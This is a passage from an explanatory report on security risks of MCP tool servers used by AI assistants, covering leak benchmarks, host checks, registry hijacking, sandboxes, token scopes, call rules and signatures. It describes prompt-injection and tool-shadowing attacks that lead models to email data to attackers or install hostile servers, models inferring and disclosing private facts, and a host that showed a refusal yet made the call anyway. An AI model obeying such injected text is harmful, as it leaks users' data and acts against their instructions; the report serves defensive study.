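The detector in *MCPHunt* looks for exact strings, either a full credential or a core of at least ten characters, so it misses secrets that the assistant encodes, summarises or paraphrases. Li and colleagues used a language model to check 150 runs that the detector had passed as clean. The model flagged 12 (8%). Four contained fragments of a secret and eight only named the type of secret or its location, so the detector seems to miss few outright copies.

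The other limits are harder to quantify. The researchers designed all the tasks themselves, each model did each task only once per simulated workplace, and none of the eight servers handled email.

A joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes included email. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks over MCP servers. About half the tasks needed more than one server. In one task, the assistant has to email a meeting summary to everyone who attended, including people from another company. The meeting notes, which come from the file server, also record that the user's company is considering suing the other company.

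Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models. Only 15% to 58% of runs met every criterion for correctness and safety, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In Singapore's runs of a task where a pushy customer asks about a late delivery, two models always gave a correct update but also broke at least one safety criterion every time, while the third model broke none. These results confirm that the problem extends to mail servers and that some models handle it far better than others, but the criteria also cover failures within one server.

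### Private facts from harmless fragments

An assistant can also infer a secret that no server sent it, and then reveal it. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give the example of a user who asks for her weekly expense report. The bank server returns a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch at the same time, and the contacts server returns a card showing that her lunch companion recruits for a competitor. Her search history contains a question about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that she may be looking for a new job and says so in the report, which goes to her manager.

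The TOP-Bench benchmark has 1,000 invented cases in which two or more tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that no single result supports. Limiting what each tool may return would not help much, because the task needs every result that contains a fragment of the evidence. A guard that tracks marked strings would have nothing to match.

The model chooses from six tools, reads prepared results from those it chose, and writes an answer. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% for tasks that needed two tools to 93.4% for tasks that needed five.

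Qiao and colleagues built every case to make the inference possible, so the 88.6% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the private facts are also less alarming than the job search. In the case the paper works through in full, the secret is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", and the answer counted as a leak mostly repeated a phrase from one tool's result. The 88.6% also counts only final answers. In a separate test of four models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the private conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts the models produced before answering. Neither figure measures whether the conclusion reached another server, which in the expense example would happen when the assistant emailed the report.

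Privacy instructions helped less here than in *MCPHunt*. Across four models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the best of three instructions lowered disclosure only from 89.4% to 86.7%. With reasoning on, the best instruction lowered it from 81.4% to 69.8%, and the models completed slightly fewer tasks. Qiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B to prefer answers that finish the task without revealing the private conclusion. On 500 separate cases, its disclosure rate fell from 78.4% to 64.8%.

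## Surveys of hosts, registries and published servers

Experimenters choose the hosts, servers and secrets they test, so their results don't show how common those conditions are elsewhere. Surveys examine the hosts people use and the servers anyone can install. They have found many missing checks but hardly any hostile servers.

### What hosts check before they run a call

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They connected each host to their own servers and ran every experiment five times per model, using up to three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). OpenAI's logs recorded which tool the model had selected, so Li and Gao could compare its choice with what the host did.

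The hosts generally ran whatever tool call the model returned, without independently checking that it used the right tool or that the arguments matched the user's request. In one test, Li and Gao removed a server and then continued an old conversation that mentioned its tools. Models sometimes called a removed tool, and none of the four hosts checked that the tool still existed before trying to run it.

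In a shadowing test, a hostile server's description gave the attacker's address as the true recipient for another server's send_email tool. The model replaced the address the user had typed, and Cursor, Windsurf and Cline sent the email in most settings. Ordinary code could have compared the two addresses. Claude Desktop blocked some of these calls but sometimes displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. All four hosts ask the user to confirm calls by default, but three hide the arguments unless the user expands the display.

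Li and Gao also put hostile text in a tool's error message. This led the model to misuse a server's tool in 37 of 50 runs, compared with 30 of 50 when the text was in a tool description. Chance could explain the difference, but the result does not support Invariant Labs' suspicion that models give tool results less weight than descriptions.

### A call that reached the wrong server

One log shows Cursor sending a call to a server that the model had not chosen.

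1. Two servers, email-mcp-server and mcp-tools, each offered a tool called send_email. Cursor listed email-mcp-server's tool first and added a prefix with the server's name to each tool.
2. The user asked the assistant to email someone the word "hola".
3. The model chose the tool from mcp-tools and gave its full name, including the prefix.
4. Cursor ignored the prefix and ran the first send_email tool in its list.
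5. The reply came from email-mcp-server, which reported that it had sent the email.

The model chose correctly, so a better model would not have prevented the error. Cursor always ran the tool of that name from the server listed first in the user's configuration file. An attacker could exploit this only if the hostile server was listed before the legitimate one, and attackers normally don't control that order.

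Cursor classified the behaviour as a functional issue. Users had similar trouble with no attacker involved. A post on Cursor's forum, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, describes a get_file_contents call meant for the note-taking program Obsidian. Cursor sent it to the GitHub server, which asked for a repository owner. In another thread, *CRITICAL BUG*, a respondent promised to escalate the misrouting to the team and suggested running only one server at a time or renaming the servers.

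Different servers often use the same tool name. Microsoft Research launched and catalogued 1,470 distinct servers from Smithery and Docker MCP Hub for *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026) reports that the survey found 775 tool-name collisions, with 32 servers offering a tool called "search". How many users encounter a collision depends on which servers they combine.

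### Applications that never ask

Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub up to June 2026 for open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They excluded very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, which left 1,723. A language model read selected source files from each application and classified the application's controls. The researchers checked 30 applications by hand and found 96.5% of the labels correct.

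Of the 1,714 applications with a clear answer, 1,076 (62.8%) run tool calls with no approval step. NextChat, for example, passes the model's request straight to the server and only logs it. Most applications let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, but 20.0% have neither this control nor an approval step. This control determines which tools can run, but it doesn't limit what text from one server can make the model do with another server's tools.

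The 62.8% is a share of projects, so an obscure chatbot counts as much as a popular one. It also excludes closed-source hosts such as Claude Desktop. Nearly a third of the projects are developer tools or infrastructure, where a prompt before every call may make little sense.

### Getting a hostile server listed and chosen

Many users find servers through public directories. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) report submitting a test server to three of these directories (Smithery, MCP.so and Glama). The server's only tool reported the weather, but it called a function whose name matched that of a harmless function nearby except for one missing letter. The documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour. All three directories accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it safe to use.

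The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code would have been right to pass it. The test is better evidence that the directories either did not read the documentation or did not act on it. The directories also link to code on GitHub instead of storing it, so an author can change the code after a directory accepts the server.

Song and colleagues then built an imitation directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning assistant. The participants did not know that any were malicious, and 15 (75%) chose at least one that was. They picked about three servers each. Someone picking three at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so the participants did about as well as chance.

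The researchers then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person found all four, eight found none, and the average was 1.15. Someone marking four servers at random would find 1.23 on average, although the paper does not report how many each participant marked. Expertise seems to have helped, because the six participants with a security role found 2.2 on average and the other 14 found 0.7.

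Most participants came through universities and research institutes, and 18 were already somewhat familiar with MCP. A less technical group might do worse, although people might also be more careful with their own accounts than with an imitation directory. In interviews, nine participants said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

### Servers that change after publication

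An attacker can also take over an existing listing. In late June and early July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries. Four of the registries (MCP.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly link to code elsewhere, while Smithery and npm hold the software themselves.

In the first four, 212 listings pointed to GitHub accounts that their owners had deleted. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, so anyone could register it and put new code at the listed address. Another 304 listings pointed to accounts that had changed names. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirect stops if someone claims the old name and recreates the repository there.

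These 516 hijackable listings make up about 1% of the 52,539 in the four directories. Li and Gao tested whether the names were free but did not check whether attackers had already claimed others. They also found nine GitHub access tokens in sample configurations on MCP.so, five of them still valid. An attacker could have used a valid token to alter an honest supplier's server.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often publishers changed their own listings. The study covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, of which 8,900 had more than one version. The registry records a description of each server, its software packages and the addresses of its remote services, and Kraishan compared these across successive versions.

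| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten server description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote service moved to a different internet host name | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same but its meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts, presumably even one that only corrects a typo, so the 40.6% is not a rate of suspicious changes. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A move may not affect everyone at once, because a user whose configuration file contains the old address would keep connecting to it.

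Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review of such a server's listing on the day of publication may have been out of date by that evening.

The registry does not store tool definitions, so the census cannot show how often suppliers changed the text that models read. A host can detect such changes only by keeping its own copy of the definitions. The 370 moves are the closest available measure of possible rug pulls, but Kraishan does not claim that any of them was malicious.

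### How many servers people combine

None of these surveys reports how many servers a typical user connects. The closest figure is in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *MCPXKIT*. They collected listings from six directories over 14 days and examined 341 client projects, of which only 65 (19.1%) could connect to several servers at once.

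That figure describes software support rather than actual use. It also gives every project equal weight, although popular hosts such as Cursor and Claude Desktop accept many servers. The share of users who could combine servers is therefore probably much higher than 19.1%. A newer dataset, *MCP-Eco* (2026), records 9,200 server declarations from projects' configuration files. It could show which servers developers combine, but its description leaves that question to future research.

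### Tools that could form a leak

The combination matters because a leak needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted tools that could supply each part. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two directories and a public list, keeping only servers they could start with a single standard command.

A language model read the tool descriptions and marked 5,666 tools as candidates. The researchers then had Cursor call those tools, and they checked the results by hand. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%).

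| Role in a leak | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

None of these tools needs a flaw, since reading files or sending emails is what they are for. The counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed hard-to-get access tokens for outside services, and others did not run reliably.

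Only two servers filled all three roles alone, so nearly every chain would have to cross from one server to another. Based on these counts, a user who picked servers at random from the 1,360 would have roughly a 1% chance of covering all three roles with three servers, 21% with ten and 60% with 20. Real users don't choose at random, and many want this combination, as in the packing-list request.

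To test whether such chains work, Zhao and colleagues built ten from popular servers, nine of which spanned more than one server. They planted hostile text where the first tool would fetch it and ran each chain ten times in Cursor, with approval prompts off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, the result the paper emphasises, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined web pages, work plans and the names of music collections, which gave the model little reason to use the tools together.

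In a second test, the researchers used a chain of web, file and email tools with several models in five hosts, and the model mattered more than the host. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. The share of chainable tools therefore measures the opportunity for attack, but is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a particular model.

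Switching off approval prompts made these tests easier for the attacker, but many people also switch them off. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let every call run automatically.

### Why the counts of dangerous servers differ

The surveys' totals measure different things. A hijackable listing is one that an attacker could take over, a vulnerable server has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a chainable tool may have no flaw. None of these is evidence that the supplier is malicious.

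| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Servers with exploitable code | 833 |
| Li and Gao | Servers with suspicious tool descriptions | 18 |
| Kraishan | Servers with a high-severity warning | 1,599 of 14,353 (11.1%) |
| Kraishan | Servers with hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0 of 14,353 |
| Padilla | Vulnerabilities found by probing live servers | 68 across 414 servers |

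Li and Gao's search for hostile descriptions found 18 servers, and the other study's search found none. Li and Gao's program flagged labels meant to get the model's attention and phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. They read the 18 descriptions and found that most belonged to demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five only told the model to call a second tool, such as one that marks an email as handled. They do not identify any of the 18 as an attack on real users.

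Kraishan's scanner looked for instructions to override earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files. It skipped files in test and demonstration folders and ignored descriptions that only warned against such attacks. Kraishan searched the official registry a year later, while the 18 came from other directories. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that crude tool poisoning was rare in published code.

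The zero count is less certain than Kraishan's upper bound of 0.027% suggests. That bound is based on all 14,353 servers whose code was available, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If the scanner could check descriptions only in those, the upper bound would be about 0.09%. Neither figure allows for disguised instructions that the scanner would miss.

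Counts of vulnerable servers depend even more on the detector. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that only 17% of those for command injection, where outside text can become a system command, were correct. Adjusting for the false warnings reduced the estimated share of servers with this weakness from 1.06% to 0.18%. After similar adjustments for the other types, the share with any high-severity weakness fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of the servers still counted accept network connections without proper authentication.

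Li and Gao scanned code only from the four directories that link elsewhere, so their 833 is not a share of the full 67,057. The rates they give for individual directories imply a total of about 31,000 entries, of which 833 is 2.7%. Duplicates complicate any such percentage, since Guo and colleagues found that 41.9% of valid projects appeared in more than one directory. They also found that about half of all raw entries were invalid or of little value.

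Testing live servers avoids some of these problems. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and probed 414 of them for weaknesses. Of these, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard login system for remote MCP servers. Padilla probed without credentials, so servers that require a login may be under-represented. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

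These weaknesses could help an attacker take over an honest server and then try to reach the others through the model, though the surveys do not show that anyone has done so. Scans of published code cannot confirm what a remote server is running. A search for hostile descriptions would have missed postmark-mcp, because its hostile line was in its code.

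## What sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts stop

A user who cannot tell which of her servers is hostile can still limit what each one does. A sandbox restricts the server's program, permissions restrict what its credentials and calls can achieve, and an approval prompt lets her refuse a call before the host sends it. Sandboxes and permissions work even if nobody recognises hostile text, but a prompt works only if the user notices that something is wrong.

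### Confining a local server

A local server runs with the user's own rights, so the file server can open her documents folder and also the host's configuration file, which may contain access tokens for her other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats this as part of the design and states that the standard input and output connection between host and server "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants the server to have fewer rights than the host must arrange that separately.

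The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, written for the November 2025 revision, recommends, but does not require, that hosts start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant more, such as access to one directory.

The usual sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the computer's files and network. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a system that puts each MCP server in a container.

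1. The server comes with a manifest, a list of the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
2. When the host starts the server, the user turns each ability into a specific permission, for example to read one folder or contact one web address.
3. The container starts with no privileges and receives only those permissions. The rest of the disk is invisible from inside it.
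4. A firewall blocks every network address that is not on the allowlist.

The user's file server would get read-only access to her trip folder and no network connection. If an attacker took over the server, its code could not read her mail token or send the packing list anywhere.

Bühler and colleagues tested this with a server that tried to steal an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key, and adding file limits stopped it from reading the key. They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and counted nine attacks that the containers stopped. One came from a weather server whose code secretly switched to a different internet address.

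The containers did not stop a shadowing attack in which a time server's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address. The time server did nothing forbidden. The model changed the recipient, and the separate wallet server sent the money through a connection it was allowed to use. Bühler and colleagues list attacks that stay within the granted permissions as a limit of their approach.

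The same would happen if the weather company supplied its server as a local program and the user ran it in a container with no file access and a single allowed connection, to the company's forecast service. The server would still have to return forecasts to the host, and a forecast can contain an instruction to email a stranger. Restricting the server to one connection also doesn't prevent a leak to the company itself. If the model puts a line from the packing list in the location argument, the server can forward it to the forecast service over that connection.

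At best, a sandbox limits a local server to the access a remote server already has. The remote weather service in the running example cannot read files on the user's laptop, but it can still attack through text.

Confining the trusted servers helps more against such text. If the file server can open only the trip folder, the model can't use it to fetch the user's tax return, whatever the forecast says. *AgentBound* gives a similar example, in which a poisoned description contains instructions to overwrite source code and post it to an outside site. The attack fails because the file server has read-only access to the code and the web server can contact only a documentation site. The mail server is harder to confine this way because its one permitted connection, to the mail provider, lets it send mail to any address. The hostile postmark-mcp package would also have kept working under this restriction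 if it sent its blind copies through Postmark's own service.

The containers added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up and less than a millisecond to an average operation, so the delay is not much of an obstacle to using them.

Writing the permissions takes more work. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers. 83.1% of the drafts included outgoing network access and 74.1% included reading files, so at least 57% included both. A general label such as "reads files, uses the network" would therefore describe most servers, honest or not, and the protection comes from naming the specific folder and address. In their system, the container also installs the server's package before it closes the firewall, which seems to give a hostile installation script a short period of open network access.

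The paper reports that 80.9% of the draft manifests were correct, but this figure comes from a small number of replies. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, who accepted 17 and rejected four. Another four were still under discussion, and the rest received no reply. In a separate check, 28 of 48 manifests exactly matched versions that two of the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the errors left out an ability the server needed, which would break the server but not expose the user.

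### The dispute over the launch command

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that the way hosts start local servers is a vulnerability. The official MCP libraries start each local server by running a command from the host's configuration, and they run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run.

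OX Security estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These numbers mainly measure how widely the mechanism has spread, since an attacker can exploit it only by influencing the command. OX demonstrated such exploitation by running commands on six live platforms. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists many web applications that let visitors enter a server configuration, which the application then ran on its own machine.

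One case bears directly on isolation between servers. Windsurf, a coding assistant, let its model edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers.

1. The user copied a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website and gave it to Windsurf.
2. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received a different text with hidden instructions.
3. The model followed them and added a new local server to the file.
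4. Windsurf started the new server at once, which ran the attacker's command on the user's machine.

OX says the attack needed no user interaction, though the user had to copy the prompt. The user never approved the new server. The hostile text came from a website, but a forecast from a remote weather server could presumably carry the same instructions. That server would then be able to run code on the user's laptop, which a remote server is not supposed to be able to do. A sandbox for the file server should also exclude the host's configuration file. Otherwise, text from another server could lead the model to make the same change through a write tool.

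Anthropic considers the behaviour expected and rejected the report because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to a statement quoted by ITPro. Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, which relies on OX's account. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with such connections. OX objects that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix the same danger.

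Anthropic's argument holds in the ordinary case, because installing a local server means running someone else's program, and no check of the launch command would make a hostile program safe. It is weaker for Windsurf, which did not ask for permission, and for the web applications, where the person who entered the command did not own the machine. Those products had their own faults, but a library that made the danger obvious might have prevented some of them.

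OX Security proposed two changes in a technical account. Developers could fix a list of commands in advance and let user input only select from it, or they could be required to set a flag acknowledging that the application accepts arbitrary commands. The flag by itself would not block anything. The list would have to specify whole commands, including their arguments, because Flowise and Upsonic already restricted which programs could run, and OX bypassed both restrictions by hiding a command in the arguments of a permitted program.

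Several suppliers that rejected OX Security's reports said the commands ran inside a sandbox such as Docker. OX agreed that this protects other users' data, but said an attacker could still steal computing time. The two sides therefore disagree more about who should add the protection than about what protection would work. Even a complete fix would not affect the text that running servers send to the model.

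### Tokens for one server and one purpose

For a remote server, credentials matter more than a sandbox. When the user connects her mail server, her provider's login service issues an OAuth access token, which the host attaches to every call. A token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, and can also have an audience, the server it is meant for.

A token's audience, the server it was issued for, prevents one server from using the token at another. Suppose the user's employer uses one login service for its mail server and an outside weather server. The host sends the weather server a token to prove who the user is. If the mail server accepted any token from that login service, the weather company could present the same token there and read the user's mail. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prevents this with two requirements. The host MUST name the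 target server when it requests a token, and each server MUST reject tokens that were not issued for it. A server also MUST NOT forward the host's token to another service, and needs a separate token for any service it calls.

The binding works only if the login service supports it. It also does not stop an attacker who steals the mail token from using it on the mail server, because that server is the token's intended audience. For that case, the Model Context Protocol recommends tokens that expire quickly.

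A narrow scope limits what anyone holding a token, including a misled host, can do with it. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with low-risk read permissions and asking for more when the user first needs them. Servers SHOULD state which scopes a request requires, so that the host does not ask for everything the server offers. If the user's token covers only searching her mail, the mail server will refuse to send a message, even if text in a forecast leads the model to try. Developers often undo this protection by using a wildcard scope or by bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts.

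The packing-list request needs permission to send, however, and an ordinary scope for sending mail covers any recipient and any text. If a forecast induces the model to call send_mail, the call therefore passes every check on the token. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of such checks, found a similar limit even when the user's permission covers only a single call. The check cannot detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

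The protocol's documentation uses "confused deputy" for a narrower login problem. Some MCP servers connect many hosts to another company's service, using one fixed identity for all the hosts. An attacker can exploit a user's earlier consent to get an authorization code in her name. The documentation requires these servers to ask for consent separately for each host application. This requirement has no effect when the user's own host, with her consent, acts on a stranger's text.

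### Servers that accept any caller

A hostile server may not need the model if it can call another server directly. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call the underlying weakness caller identity confusion. A server logs in to an outside service once, then uses that login to carry out calls from any program that can reach it. One Slack server they examined logs in at start-up with a powerful token, so any caller can read and post messages without a token of its own.

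Researchers analysed the code of 6,137 servers and ran some of the tools to see whether a call succeeded without a new check. They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as vulnerable. The paper's breakdown lists 2,554 as secure and leaves 737 in neither group, so the vulnerable share of the 5,400 with a verdict is about 53%. Popular projects did no better, with only 34.8% of the servers in the breakdown that had more than 1,000 GitHub stars classed as secure. A separate look at 87 widely used MCP projects found eight with faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

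The 46.4% figure counts missing checks, whether or not an attacker can reach the server. The study includes servers that communicate through standard input and output, which normally only the host that started them can call. For those servers, a missing check may do no harm until someone exposes them to a network. Model Context Protocol recommends standard input and output for local servers partly because it limits who can call them. For local servers that use HTTP, it recommends a token or a restricted channel.

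In the running example, the weakness would matter if the mail server ran on the laptop and listened on a network port. A hostile file server could then call search_mail directly, without going through the host. The mail server could stop this by checking its caller, and a sandbox could stop it by blocking the file server's local connections. But when the weather company's text leads the model to make the call, the caller is the user's own host, so the call passes the mail server's check.

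### Rules for each call

A host can also check the content of a call against what the user asked for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the model and the tools. The program compares every call with a list of rules, each of which names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and blocks any call that fits no rule.

For the packing-list request, the rules might allow get_weather only with "New York", read_file only with the trip file, and send_mail only to the friend's address. Ordinary code enforcing these rules would then block an email to a stranger. It would also block a get_weather call with the packing list in the location argument, which neither a sandbox nor a token can block.

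Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's words before any tool has returned a result. The model may propose changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would allow any call the old rules did not. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. A hostile forecast might fool the model that drafts the rules, but it cannot widen them unless the user approves the change or a setting approves it automatically.

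Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another prompt injection benchmark.

| Test | Attack success without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Task completion changed little. These results come from the least careful setting, in which the system automatically approved every widening of the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every widening, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. The researchers also moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and connected them to three existing agent systems, where attacks succeeded about 1% of the time.

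These results are much better than those from instructing the model, but the benchmarks mostly put hostile text in data that legitimate tools return. They provide weaker evidence about a supplier that designs its tools to get past the rules. Most of the attacks that survived on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. A model drafting rules would likewise have trouble recognizing the helper tools in *Les Dissonances* as hostile, because they looked like a normal part of the job.

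The AgentDojo tests also always allowed certain read-only tools that the researchers considered harmless. If a host treated get_weather that way, the packing list could still leak through the location argument. Rules also seldom specify the text of a message, since the model has to write it, so the friend could still receive the whole trip file, including the passport number.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and because hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody reviews the changes it flags. That review is difficult when a user says "do what Alice's email asks", because the legitimate new permissions and the attacker's both come from tool results.

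### What a user can catch

Approval prompts appear when the user installs a server, logs in to a service or is about to have the host call a tool for her. The Model Context Protocol has its strictest rules for installation. A host that adds local servers with one click MUST show the exact command in full, warn that it will run code, and wait for explicit approval. This prompt can expose a strange command, but it reveals little about a hostile package with an ordinary name. The command for postmark-mcp, for example, would have looked right.

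An approval prompt before a tool call can catch more, because it can show the user details that only she can judge. She knows her friend's address and would probably notice a different one, and she might wonder why a weather service needs her packing list. But the host has to display the arguments in full, and most of the hosts that Li and Gao tested did not do so by default. A prompt does little against a false forecast, because the call that fetched it was legitimate, or against code that misuses a call after the user approves it.

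OX Security found that the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot could all be led to propose the kind of configuration change that compromised Windsurf. According to OX, all four asked for at least one approval before making the change, and their suppliers therefore did not consider the problem a vulnerability. But OX also notes that a user could approve the edit without knowing what it contained. An approval prompt stops the attack only if the user reads the configuration file and understands that a new entry will run a program. Majeed and colleagues found that many open-source applications have no approval step at all.

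Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. It could easily develop, because nearly every prompt concerns a legitimate call and approving without reading almost always turns out well. The evidence for it among MCP users is indirect. Song and colleagues' interviews and the usage statistics that Zhao and colleagues cite suggest that people check less as they gain experience, though some may have made a sensible choice for low-risk work. Neither result measures how often tired users approve attacks they would have refused when alert, and Maloyan and Namiot assume attentive users in their figures for approval prompts.

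Asking for approval less often may therefore protect users better than asking every time. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed rule changes widened the assistant's permissions and so needed approval. These prompts are also more informative, because they appear when the assistant tries to do something that the user's request did not seem to need. It is still unclear whether people read these rarer prompts more carefully.

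### Controls and attack paths

The table assumes that each control is correctly set up. "Rules" means a check of each call's tool and arguments, as in Progent.

| Attack path | Sandbox | Scopes and server-bound tokens | Rules | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local server's code reads another server's files or credentials | Stops it | Limit what a stolen token can do | No effect | Only by refusing the installation |
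| A local server calls another server directly | Stops it if local connections are blocked | Stop it if the other server checks its caller | No effect | No effect |
| A server uses the token it received at another server | No effect | Stop it | No effect | No effect |
| Text from the weather server causes an email to a stranger | No effect | Stop it only if the token does not permit sending | Stop it if they fix the recipient | Can catch it |
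| The model puts private data in the location argument | No effect | No effect | Stop it if they fix the location | Can catch it if the argument is visible |
| The model includes too much private data in an email to the right person | Limits which files it can come from | Limit which data the model can fetch | Rarely stop it | Can catch it if she reads the message |
| A server returns false data | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
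| The mail server's own code copies messages to an attacker | Stops it only if the code contacts a new address | No effect | No effect | No effect |

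## Verifying servers with signatures, pinned definitions and scans

Sandboxes and permissions limit what a hostile server can do, while verification is meant to show in advance whether a server deserves trust. A signature can show who published it, a stored record of its definitions can show whether they have changed since the user approved them, and a scanner can look for malicious text or behaviour. A server can pass all these checks and still harm the others. The weather company could sign its server under its real name, pass a scan, keep the description of get_weather unchanged for a year, and then return a forecast containing an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger.

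### A signed statement and a gate in the host

A publisher digitally signs a text with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The signature doesn't show that the text is true, and the person checking it still has to know whose key it is.

Attested Tool-Server Admission, which Metere published in May 2026, uses signatures to decide which servers a host may use.

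1. The supplier writes a short statement of the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the level of sensitive data it may handle. It signs the statement and publishes it at a fixed address on the server's site.
2. Before the first tool call, the host downloads the statement and looks up the signer's public key in its trust root, a list of keys that the host's operator has chosen to accept.
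3. The host checks that the key has not expired, that the operator lets this signer vouch for the stated clearance, and that the signature matches the text. It also checks that the clearance is high enough for the planned use. If the statement names the sites where it is valid, the server must be on one of them.
4. If any check fails, a host in strict mode refuses the server. In the lenient mode, the host gets a warning and may go ahead.
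5. On every later call, the host repeats these checks and looks up the tool in a list that the operator has approved for that server. It refuses any tool that is not on the list before sending anything.

Whoever operates the host chooses which keys and tools to trust. A company can give this job to its security staff, but a private user would have to do it herself or accept someone else's choices.

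Metere designed the system so that his company's agent could search and draft mail through Google's Gmail server but not delete the mailbox. Google publishes no such statement, so the host uses a signed configuration instead. In this case, the protection therefore comes mainly from the list of approved tools.

To test the gate, Metere had a language model generate 14,378 forged statements and 27,025 tool names meant to slip past the list. The host refused all of them. Since the host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, this mostly confirms that the code follows its specification. Metere acknowledges that the gate doesn't inspect what an admitted server returns or stop it from misbehaving through its approved tools.

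The design also does not cover tool descriptions. The signed statement omits them, and the list of approved tools restricts only calls, so the model still chooses from the server's own list. A forbidden tool's description could therefore shadow send_mail even though the host would never run that tool.

### Other proposals and their authorities

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that suppliers sign their tool definitions. The signature covers a tool's name, description, argument schema, version number and required permissions. Any change requires a new version, a new signature and fresh approval from the user. An intruder who took over the weather company's server but not its signing key could not alter the description of get_weather without invalidating the signature. But the company could still sign a hostile description itself.

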